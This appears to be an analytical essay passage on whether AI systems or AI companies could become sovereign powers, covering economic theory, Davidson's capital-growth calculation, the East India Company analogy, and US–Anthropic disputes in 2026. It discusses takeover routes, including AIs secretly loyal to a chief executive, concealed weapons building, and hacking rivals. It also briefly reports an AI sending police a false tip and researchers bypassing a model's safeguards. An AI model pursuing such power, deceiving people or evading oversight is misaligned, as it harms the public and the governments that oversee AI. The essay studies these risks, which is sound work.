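Even if many AIs got started, a few might be able to run almost everything more cheaply than the rest. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued this in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, so managers have to monitor them, and departments hide information from each other. At some size, these costs cancel the advantages, and the company stops growing.

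Like Bostrom, Dai expected a unified AI to avoid most of these costs. Copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same chief executive, could ask each other for information and expect an honest answer. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thought some countries might realize this, put all their productive resources under a single AGI, and out-compete countries that refused to.

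In the discussion under Dai's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that, in his experience, large companies struggled less because employees had the wrong aims than because the company's plan was too big and complicated for any of them to understand. Loyal AIs might have that problem too. Dai replied that an AI-run company could let its divisions operate almost as separate firms and coordinate them only where the benefits justified it. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were probably the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had remarked that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

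Shah also doubted that efficiency would decide the outcome, because laws already prevent many monopolies from merging and less efficient countries don't vanish. Dai answered that such a country would lose resources and bargaining power until its opinions hardly mattered. He recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but admitted that this was also a warning about using theory to predict the future. The warning applies with some force to his own argument, which is also a theoretical case for central planning.

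Some observers expect AI to make organisations smaller. Alex Pentland of Stanford writes in Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) that AI tools already let small teams run large, complex operations. He imagines an economy like San Francisco's, with 90,000 small and medium-sized businesses for 600,000 people of working age. He and Dai could both be partly right, because AI can make it cheaper to deal with both outsiders and colleagues. But Pentland's small firms would still rely on somebody's courts and police, and a single government can provide those for all 90,000 businesses in a city.

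A theory about countries is therefore a better guide than one about firms. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) treats the number of countries as the result of a trade-off. A larger country is harder to invade, and more taxpayers share the cost of its army and courts. But more people with different preferences also have to live under the same policies. Without that drawback, the theory would predict one world state.

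Trade shifts the balance. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, give a model in which the market open to a country is, in effect:

*S* + (1 − *S*)*ω*

Here *S* is the country's share of the world, and *ω* measures openness to trade, from 0 when borders are closed to 1 when trade is free. If borders are closed, a country with 20 percent of the world has a market 20 times as large as a country with 1 percent. If *ω* is 0.5, their markets are 0.6 and 0.505, so the larger country's market is only about a fifth larger. Openness makes small countries viable, and the number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002. Trade doesn't explain all of that increase, since much of it came from the end of the European empires and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

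If Dai is right, most of the disadvantage of size in this theory disappears. An AI whose copies shared its goals could expand without internal disagreement, and whether its human subjects disagreed might not matter to it. The disadvantage would return if two AIs with different goals considered merging, because each would have to accept some of the other's policies. So the number of powers might roughly match the number of AIs with distinct goals that became independent, minus those that others conquered or bought out. Trade would help small powers survive if they could buy chips abroad, and an embargo would make survival harder.

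There would probably be fewer sovereign AIs than today's roughly two hundred states. In the 1997 model, democratisation leads to secession, but sovereign AIs might never let their subjects vote to leave. Alesina and Spolaore also expected demand for independence to stay high as long as the world was democratic, peaceful and open (*What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, E-International Relations), and a world of sovereign AIs might be none of these.

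### The candidates in late 2026

Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build their own models. China has dozens of developers, and Gul names 15, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Some had unlikely beginnings. DeepSeek was a side project at a hedge fund, and Xiaomi, which sells over a hundred products, released its first models only in 2025. Europe has far fewer developers, and the best known is the French company Mistral. Segal counts three notable European models in 2024, compared with 40 American and 15 Chinese ones.

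*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes national AI programmes in the European Union, India, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. Their aims are often cultural. South Korea, for example, began developing its own models partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea holds, as disputed with Japan. Singapore's SEA-LION handles Indonesian languages better than the leading companies' models. A country can achieve aims like these with a model far behind the frontier.

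Seven American companies, 15 Chinese ones, Mistral and seven national programmes add up to 30 candidates, and this count is about the best support for the estimate of a few dozen. But the candidates are very unequal, and many depend on each other. Yew and colleagues compare companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the American and British oil companies that once held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The host countries were formally sovereign, but foreign companies controlled their most important industry.

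Clancy and Naugle would measure this dependence as the share, from 0 to 1, of a country's AI computing power and frontier models that comes from sources it controls. A country that ran its own models on a foreign company's cloud would score well on models and badly on computing power. Segal doubts that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states can close the gap, and he thinks they never will if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of money and energy and start improving themselves.

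Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary widely. In Epoch AI's comparison through December 2025, the gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every frontier model since 2023 was American. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at four months for models with downloadable weights. Ahmed's late-November figure of up to nine months refers to where Chinese models may be heading.

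The gap is easier to interpret in months than in percentages. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47, about 11 to 12 points (roughly 20 percent) below the leading closed models. That sounds much worse than 3 percent, although both figures compare top Chinese models with top American ones. A gap in months can be used directly in the lead-time formula. At today's pace, a lag of four to nine months leaves China a serious rival, but the same lag would leave it far behind if ability doubled every two weeks.

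### Why a simple count misleads

A list of 30 candidates, or 24 sovereign AIs, gives the weakest the same weight as the strongest. A better measure is the effective number, which political scientists use to count parties in a parliament. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

If 24 powers had equal shares of the world's resources, the effective number would be 24. It would be much lower if three of them had 30, 25 and 10 percent and the other 21 split the remaining 35 percent evenly. The squares of the three largest shares are 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.01, and the squares of the other 21 together add less than 0.006. The total is about 0.168, and the effective number is 1 divided by that total, or about 5.9. The earlier illustration with 24 powers has an effective number of about 7.8 if shares are measured in chips.

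The same method gives very different results for today's world depending on whether states or companies count as powers. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of AI computing power, and China had 15 percent, which gives an effective number of about 1.7 countries. Five companies held 71 percent between them, so the effective number of companies could be nearly ten, but only if those five had equal shares and every other owner's share was tiny, which is not the case. Counting companies instead of states therefore changes the answer far more than adding another dozen small developers would.

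The effective number has limits too. A world where one power holds 41 percent of the resources and hundreds of tiny powers hold the rest also scores about 5.9, though the largest power would be much closer to dominating the world than any of the 24 powers in the first example. Shares of resources also don't measure the harm a power can threaten. North Korea's share of the world economy is close to zero, but much larger countries have to plan around it because it has nuclear weapons.

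## Could an AI company become a sovereign power?

Every leading AI company operates under the law of some state. A company would become sovereign only if it could refuse its home government's orders and the government could do nothing about it. In the usual account of how that might happen, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, and the army and police come to depend on it. The company then builds its own factories and machines, and finally has enough force to refuse orders. Even then, the AI itself would be sovereign only if it, rather than the company's executives, made the final decisions.

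### From the best AI to the power to refuse

A lead of a few months could turn into a monopoly if AI research sped up enough, but the company would also have to hold on to it. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and economic growth, suggested several ways to do this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Better demonstrations of its AI could attract enough investment for the company to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules, fight antitrust cases in court, or hack its rivals to sabotage them. An online commenter on the paper suggested that the company could persuade the government to pool American computing power in one project to beat China, with small print that put the company's leaders and AI in charge.

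The second step is dependence, and Cotra gives the clearest account of it. People will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. Auditors may need it against automated fraud, and police may need their own drones against drones that can hunt down anyone. Each of these purchases is sensible, but if one company's AI is far better than the rest, the army and police end up relying on a single supplier. Cotra says the government would in effect be run by "foreign double agents" if that company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive rather than the ordinary chain of command.

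Armies already depend on companies for most of their weapons, and no arms maker has become sovereign as a result. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, but the pilots answer to the air force. An AI company could supply both the aircraft and the pilot, so its influence wouldn't end at delivery. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a partial precedent. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend its coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. He could refuse because the service always ran through SpaceX's satellites. In response to this kind of dependence, the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine the next year, which gave it more say. A contract would help less against a company that had no competitors and didn't fear the courts.

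Cotra also describes a company that skips the second step. It doesn't sell its best AI to anyone, including the government, and uses it to develop advanced weapons that could threaten the US military. The company would avoid years of negotiation with generals, but it would have to build and test the weapons in secret or get so far ahead that being discovered no longer mattered.

She suggests two rules to prevent this. The first would require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that nobody inside could have much better AI than everyone outside. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A third party would have to verify that companies followed either rule.

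The sale rule deals with a company that hoards its AI, but it does nothing about double agents, since a buyer can't easily tell whom a model is loyal to. If a model was useful for research but too dangerous to sell, the rule would also force the company to release it or stop using it. The obedience rule does address loyalty, but a company with customers in a hundred countries would have to decide whose law its AI should obey. Verification may be harder than either. Inspectors might need an AI as capable as the one they were inspecting, and if the company had a monopoly, they would have to get it from the company.

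### Davidson's calculation

A company with a monopoly on AI would still need factories, mines and power stations, and other people own nearly all of them. Davidson asked how quickly it could build its own. He used a demanding test of whether the company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world combined, and so produce more than half of the world's output. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Forethought estimates that the buildings, machines and other capital behind it are worth about four times that, or $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would need robots and factories that could build more robots and factories.

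Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital, which Davidson considers generous, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubles every month, the result is:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

That is more than everyone else has. But Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrives. At that rate, nine months is only three-quarters of a doubling, and the company ends up with about $1.7 trillion, less than half of one percent of the world's total.

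| Capital doubles every | After nine months, $1 trillion becomes | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| Year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The times in the table are calculated with no growth in anyone else's capital. If that capital grew by 3 percent a year, the time in the last row would be about five months longer, but the capital could grow much faster if other companies and countries had AGI too.

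Davidson later added a note that made the outcome look more plausible. He had originally reasoned that once the rest of the world had AGI, its greater number of factories would let it build more machines than the company, learn more from building them, and stay ahead for good. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asked why he had used the growth rate immediately after AGI, when growth should speed up later. Davidson came to agree that he had started his comparison too early. His reasoning only works once the two sides have equally good AI, which might not happen until the intelligence explosion had ended and better software alone no longer brought quick gains. By then the company would have had AI much more capable than the first AGI, and more time to experiment with robots.

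The same commenter pointed out that capital needn't double every month from the start. It could begin by doubling every 2.4 months, provided that the doubling time kept shrinking and fell by half over every three doublings. Nine doublings would then take:

2.4 × (3 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻³) ≈ 9.1 months

Davidson thought the most plausible version had a lead of about six months, only $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time of about a month that kept shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4 percent of the world's total. If it shrank at the commenter's rate, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the doubling time shrinks, and nobody has seen factories multiply like that. A modern chip plant takes years to build. Davidson said he would still bet against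 the company, though with less confidence than before.

Sovereignty requires much less than this. By Davidson's four-to-one rule, France has about $13 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every year would match France in less than four years, even if the doubling never sped up. Another commenter argued that, even on Davidson's own test, a company with so much skilled labour wouldn't need half of the world's physical capital to outgrow everyone else.

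The slower route would give a government four years, which is plenty of time to notice a private industrial economy the size of France's and respond. According to Forethought's essay, a government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could turn its industry into military power. Davidson concluded that a company could outgrow the world only if governments did not intervene, and he thought this outcome plausible but unlikely.

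### A company that did acquire an army

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600. The charter gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and they raised about £68,000 for the first voyage. Charles II later let the company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers and coin money in India, and he rented Bombay to it for £10 a year. These powers were of little use against a strong opponent. In 1686 the company went to war with the Mughal empire, one of the richest states in the world, and lost. It had to ask for the emperor's pardon and pay him 150,000 rupees.

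Its opportunity came when the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century. At Plassey in 1757, the company's officer Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000 under the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. He won largely because Bengali bankers and one of the nawab's commanders had agreed to betray the nawab. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where some 20 million people lived, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people to tax. It had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750, 26,000 in 1763, 67,000 in 1778 and roughly 200,000 by the early 1800s. Between 1750 and 1778 its army doubled about every six years, which is fast for an army but far slower than the growth in any row of the table.

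Indian rulers came to depend on the company much as Cotra fears governments could come to depend on an AI company. Under what the British called subsidiary alliances, a ruler reduced or disbanded his own forces and paid for company troops to protect him. Hyderabad signed one in 1798 and dismissed its French-trained regiments. Awadh, a large state in northern India, gave up about half its territory in 1801 to pay for the company's troops. The company annexed the rest in 1856, when Awadh's ruler had no army capable of stopping it.

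The company never gained this kind of hold over Britain. Even with Bengal's taxes, it was often short of money, partly because of its wars. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population, by some estimates as many as 10 million people, and in 1772 a banking crisis left the company unable to pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and, in exchange, limited its dividends and put a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta.

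Many members of Parliament owned the company's stock or had made money in India, and their influence helped delay government control. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox introduced a bill to take control of India away from the company's directors. The company campaigned against it, and George III got the House of Lords to reject it. But in August 1784 Parliament passed a milder act, which still placed the company's political and military decisions under a government board. Parliament opened most trade with India to other British merchants in 1813 and ordered the company to stop trading in 1833. After many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. The company continued to exist until 1874 but had almost nothing left to do.

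The East India Company was close to sovereign in India for about a century while remaining subject to the government in London. An AI company might similarly obey a strong government at home while dominating a small country whose army, courts and power grid ran on its AI. People in that country might see little difference between the company and a sovereign power.

### Why states put up with company-states

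*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), by the political scientist Swati Srivastava, examines how the company's managers and shareholders understood its authority, using records of 16,740 of their meetings between 1678 and 1795. At first they described this authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament. As the company fought wars and negotiated peace, they began to claim it as the company's own right. British politicians had long tolerated some vagueness about who was sovereign in India, since overlapping authorities were normal at the time. They were much less tolerant of a second sovereign based in London, and they responded by insisting on the state's supremacy.

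If Srivastava is right, an AI company that wanted to become sovereign would be wise to keep calling itself a contractor for as long as possible. That would make the early stages hard to recognise, because an ambitious company would describe itself the same way as an obedient one.

*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, explains why states created such companies. It compares the English company with several others, including the Dutch East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, and calls them all company-states. Rulers in the seventeenth century wanted trade and influence on other continents but lacked the money and officials to pursue them, so they gave private investors a monopoly and some powers of government. The arrangement broke down as wars became more expensive, states became able to do the work themselves, and people came to think that private firms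 shouldn't hold public power.

Part of this explanation fits AI well. Governments want the best AI, cannot build it themselves, and rely on investors who can. But the belief that private firms shouldn't govern is now so common that a company would probably face resistance long before it had an army. The last company-states also did badly as businesses. The British South Africa Company, for example, ruled what is now Zimbabwe for more than thirty years without paying its shareholders a dividend.

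The comparison also fails in other ways. The East India Company's monopoly came from a charter, which Parliament had to renew every twenty years from 1793, so ministers had regular chances to demand something in return. An AI company's monopoly would come from its lead over competitors, which nobody would have to renew. However, no government has authorised an AI company to wage war, and a company that raised an army today would be breaking the law.

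Distance protected the East India Company as well. A letter from London to Calcutta took about six months, so ministers often learned of a war after the company had won it. By contrast, police could quickly reach many AI companies' headquarters and data centres. Speed might provide some of the same protection as distance, since thousands of copies of an AI could make more decisions in a day than officials could review in a year. But this protection is weaker because, unless somebody stops them, officials can cut off a data centre's electricity without understanding what it is doing.

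An AI company would also lack territory to tax. Bengal's peasants had to pay the East India Company's taxes whether or not they wanted anything from it. An AI company's customers can cancel, and its investors can lose confidence in a bad year, so its income is much less secure than a tax. A monopoly would make cancelling harder, but the company would still need land for its power stations and factories, and nearly all land already belongs to a state. It could lease some from a poor country, much as the East India Company leased its first trading posts, and build up its strength there.

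### Companies that negotiate beside governments

AI companies already do some things that look like diplomacy. In November 2018, Microsoft, Google and Facebook joined more than 50 governments in backing the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a legally non-binding declaration launched by French president Emmanuel Macron. The United States and China did not join at its launch. By early December 2026, several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to ten principles for responsible AI. The negotiations began two months earlier, when King Charles III invited companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

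International law treats companies' agreements differently from those between states, so a company that signs a document alongside France doesn't become France's equal. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran's 1933 agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, not a treaty, even though the British government had helped to bring it about.

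AI companies' arrangements in the United States in 2026 affect more of what governments normally do. In August the companies accepted a voluntary framework for the government to review their most advanced models. The administration didn't plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The next month OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The idea was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers.

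Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted a body that involved the government. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of an American report, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of new models, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

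FINRA's authority is delegated by government, as the East India Company's was at first. American law requires most brokers to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Without government oversight, the AI companies' body would have only the authority its members chose to give it, and a company that disliked its rules could leave. The body could still be powerful if customers and insurers demanded its approval, and some people in the industry fear that it would shut out competitors, especially developers of freely downloadable models.

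On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Some of the companies were already doing some of these things. Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also said it was "morally binding" and that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

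The companies also began making their own plans to share their wealth. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes these plans as part of a "self-governing structure" and compares the companies in size to industrialised nations. Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving the US government 5 percent of his company.

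Comparing companies' market value with nations' GDP makes the companies look larger than they are, because market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a nation produces in one year. Giving money away, even on this scale, also isn't the same as governing. Andrew Carnegie paid for about 2,500 libraries but gained no power to tax. Altman's proposal would give the government a larger role in his company.

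Critics of the idea that AI companies are becoming sovereign can therefore reply that a company can influence a government without being independent of it. The American companies regulate themselves because the president prefers it, and a president can change his mind. The accord itself allows its terms to be made law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the White House announced that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen note that it called this "not optional". In June of that year, when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, the company withdrew them rather than defy the order.

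This reply is right about 2026, but influence can still matter if it delays government action until the government is too dependent to act. Zuckerberg and Huang helped stall a regulator, though they had no power to disobey one. The East India Company's campaign against Fox's bill delayed government control by about eight months, which made little difference to a company whose army took six years to double. Eight months is nearly all the time a company would need in the fastest case in Davidson's calculation.

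## Would governments take the AI companies over first?

A government already has most of what an AI company would need to become sovereign: territory, police, an army, courts and the right to tax. It can also seize almost anything the company owns in the country. The company's employees live under the state's laws, and most would presumably hand over the passwords rather than go to prison. A government that acted early enough could absorb an AI company far faster than Britain absorbed the East India Company.

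If governments took over the AI companies first, sovereign AIs would grow out of ministries and armies, and there would be fewer of them. The 22 American and Chinese candidates counted earlier would be reduced to two. A government's AI would not be sovereign at first, because officials would have the final say over it, but it would start with an army and a territory, which a company would have to build or lease.

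Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this reasoning to the first project that builds AGI. The project's leaders must decide whom the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Its board would then in effect be a world government. Forethought considers a private company less likely to gain this much power than a single government or a group of governments, because the company's own government starts with much more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear.

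If a government runs the project, no higher authority at home can stop it. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading government gave them the model's weights. Forethought thinks this pressure would work less well against a group of governments, which would be stronger, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

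The argument about companies depends on the government noticing in time, and a company whose strength is mostly in software may look ordinary until quite late. The argument also concerns ruling the world, and a company could become one of several powers with much less power than that would take. If foreign threats did force a government to share its AI's weights, several governments would run copies of the same AI, which is a plausible beginning for a world of several powers.

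### From contracts to nationalisation

A government can control a company without owning it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of American arms makers, which are private companies, most of them publicly traded. The government is their main customer. It decides which employees may see classified information, places inspectors in their factories, and can stop foreigners from buying the companies. The table lists the main means of control, from lightest to heaviest.

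| Means | What the government gains | American precedent | Use on AI companies by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A customer's influence over the product | Fighter aircraft | Pentagon contracts with several developers |
| Licences | A veto before a company builds or sells | Nuclear power stations, new medicines | No federal licence; voluntary review of new models |
| Export controls | A veto over foreign users | Encryption software in the 1990s | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
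| Compulsory orders | First call on what the company makes | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with one |
| Part ownership | Votes, a board seat or a veto | About 10 percent of Intel, 2025 | Sam Altman suggested 5 percent of OpenAI |
| Nationalisation | Full control | Railways, 1917 to 1920 | None |

Export controls restrict a company more than their place in the table suggests. American law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. AI companies employ many foreigners, so an export control on a company's model can stop some of its own researchers from using it.

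Full nationalisation is hard to carry out lawfully in the United States. The Constitution requires the government to pay owners fair compensation, and a company worth $2 trillion would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The president also needs legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. Congress would first have to pass a law giving the president that power, as it once did for the railways.

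### The soft nationalisation thesis

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers argued that the United States government would gain control of AI companies step by step, using contracts, licences, security rules and threats, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this "soft nationalisation", and expected it instead of a single government project like the Manhattan Project. They listed thirteen kinds of lever, from mild ones, such as a duty to report large training runs, to severe ones, such as approving a company's executives or restricting its researchers' travel.

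Their reasons were partly practical. The leading laboratories belong to, or depend on, some of the world's largest companies, and separating them would be difficult and expensive. American politicians also tend to think their country leads because of competition. Above all, the researchers thought a government could get what it wanted for national security without the trouble of owning the laboratories.

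One reader objected that these obstacles would matter only if politicians regarded AI as a normal technology, because a government that seriously expected superintelligence would find a way around the lawyers and the cost. The researchers replied that control differs from ownership, and that a government might want a great deal of control over weapons and hacking but very little over office software. They also expected politicians to take several years to become that worried, and to try many of the milder measures first.

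This disagreement is about how frightened the government would be, so evidence from 2026 can resolve only part of it. But three of the thesis's claims can be checked against events: that the government would act for reasons of national security, that it would stop short of owning the companies, and that its control would keep growing. Anthropic's dealings with the American government are the best test so far.

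### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for national security agencies, and some agencies were already using them on classified networks. The next month it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It loosened its usual terms for this work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a federal appeals court described it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the term. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government give its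 orders priority. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

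Both sides had a serious argument. An army can't easily plan around a tool that might refuse an order the army's lawyers have approved, and no voter chose Anthropic to decide what soldiers may do. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had signed a contract anyway. The dispute was also about who makes the final decisions on the use of force, a power that is part of what makes a state sovereign. Anthropic could refuse to supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not decide how the Pentagon fought, because other companies were ready to take its place.

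The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

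On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings favouring the government since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under one law, while Lin's ruling against the use of the other remains in effect.

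### The export controls of June 2026

While these cases were in court, the White House was working on a way to examine new models before their release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days but didn't require a licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed out that it would create secret government tests of AI models and a review period before release.

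Ten days later the government intervened much more forcefully. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

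In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected that the order followed no clear or transparent legal process, and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but it obeyed the order before making its case.

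The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 was in "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on rules for these models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

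Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on those commitments. The company would let government evaluators test important models and their safeguards before release, assign its own engineers to help them, and provide computing power for government research. It said some of this continued earlier work. Even so, in 18 days the government had obtained from one company much of what the executive order had only requested. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied without a formal order.

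The 2024 thesis fits these events quite well. The government cited national security, controlled who could use a model, and bought no part of Anthropic. In one of the researchers' illustrative scenarios, the government doesn't restrict the sharing of important AI research with foreigners until late 2029.

But its control didn't grow steadily. The president weakened one order in May, then his officials imposed a much harsher one in June and withdrew it before the end of the month. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out rather than bringing it under tighter control, so the military had less say over how the company trained its next model. The designation may still have given the government more influence over the other developers, since they saw what could happen to them if they refused.

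### China's hold on its AI companies

China's government already has most of the powers that the American researchers imagined. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register them with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment that includes checks on political content. More than 300 services had registered by early 2025. In practice this requirement amounts to a licence, and no American company needs one like it from the federal government. A 2017 law also requires every Chinese organisation to assist the intelligence services.

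The Chinese state sometimes gains a large say in a company by taking a very small stake, known as a golden share. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. Press reports in 2025 said that DeepSeek staff faced limits on foreign travel and that regulators had ordered large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

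Chinese companies also have little chance of winning against the state in court. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for several months. Amodei, by contrast, publicly refused the demand from the head of the Pentagon, sued him, and won one of two cases.

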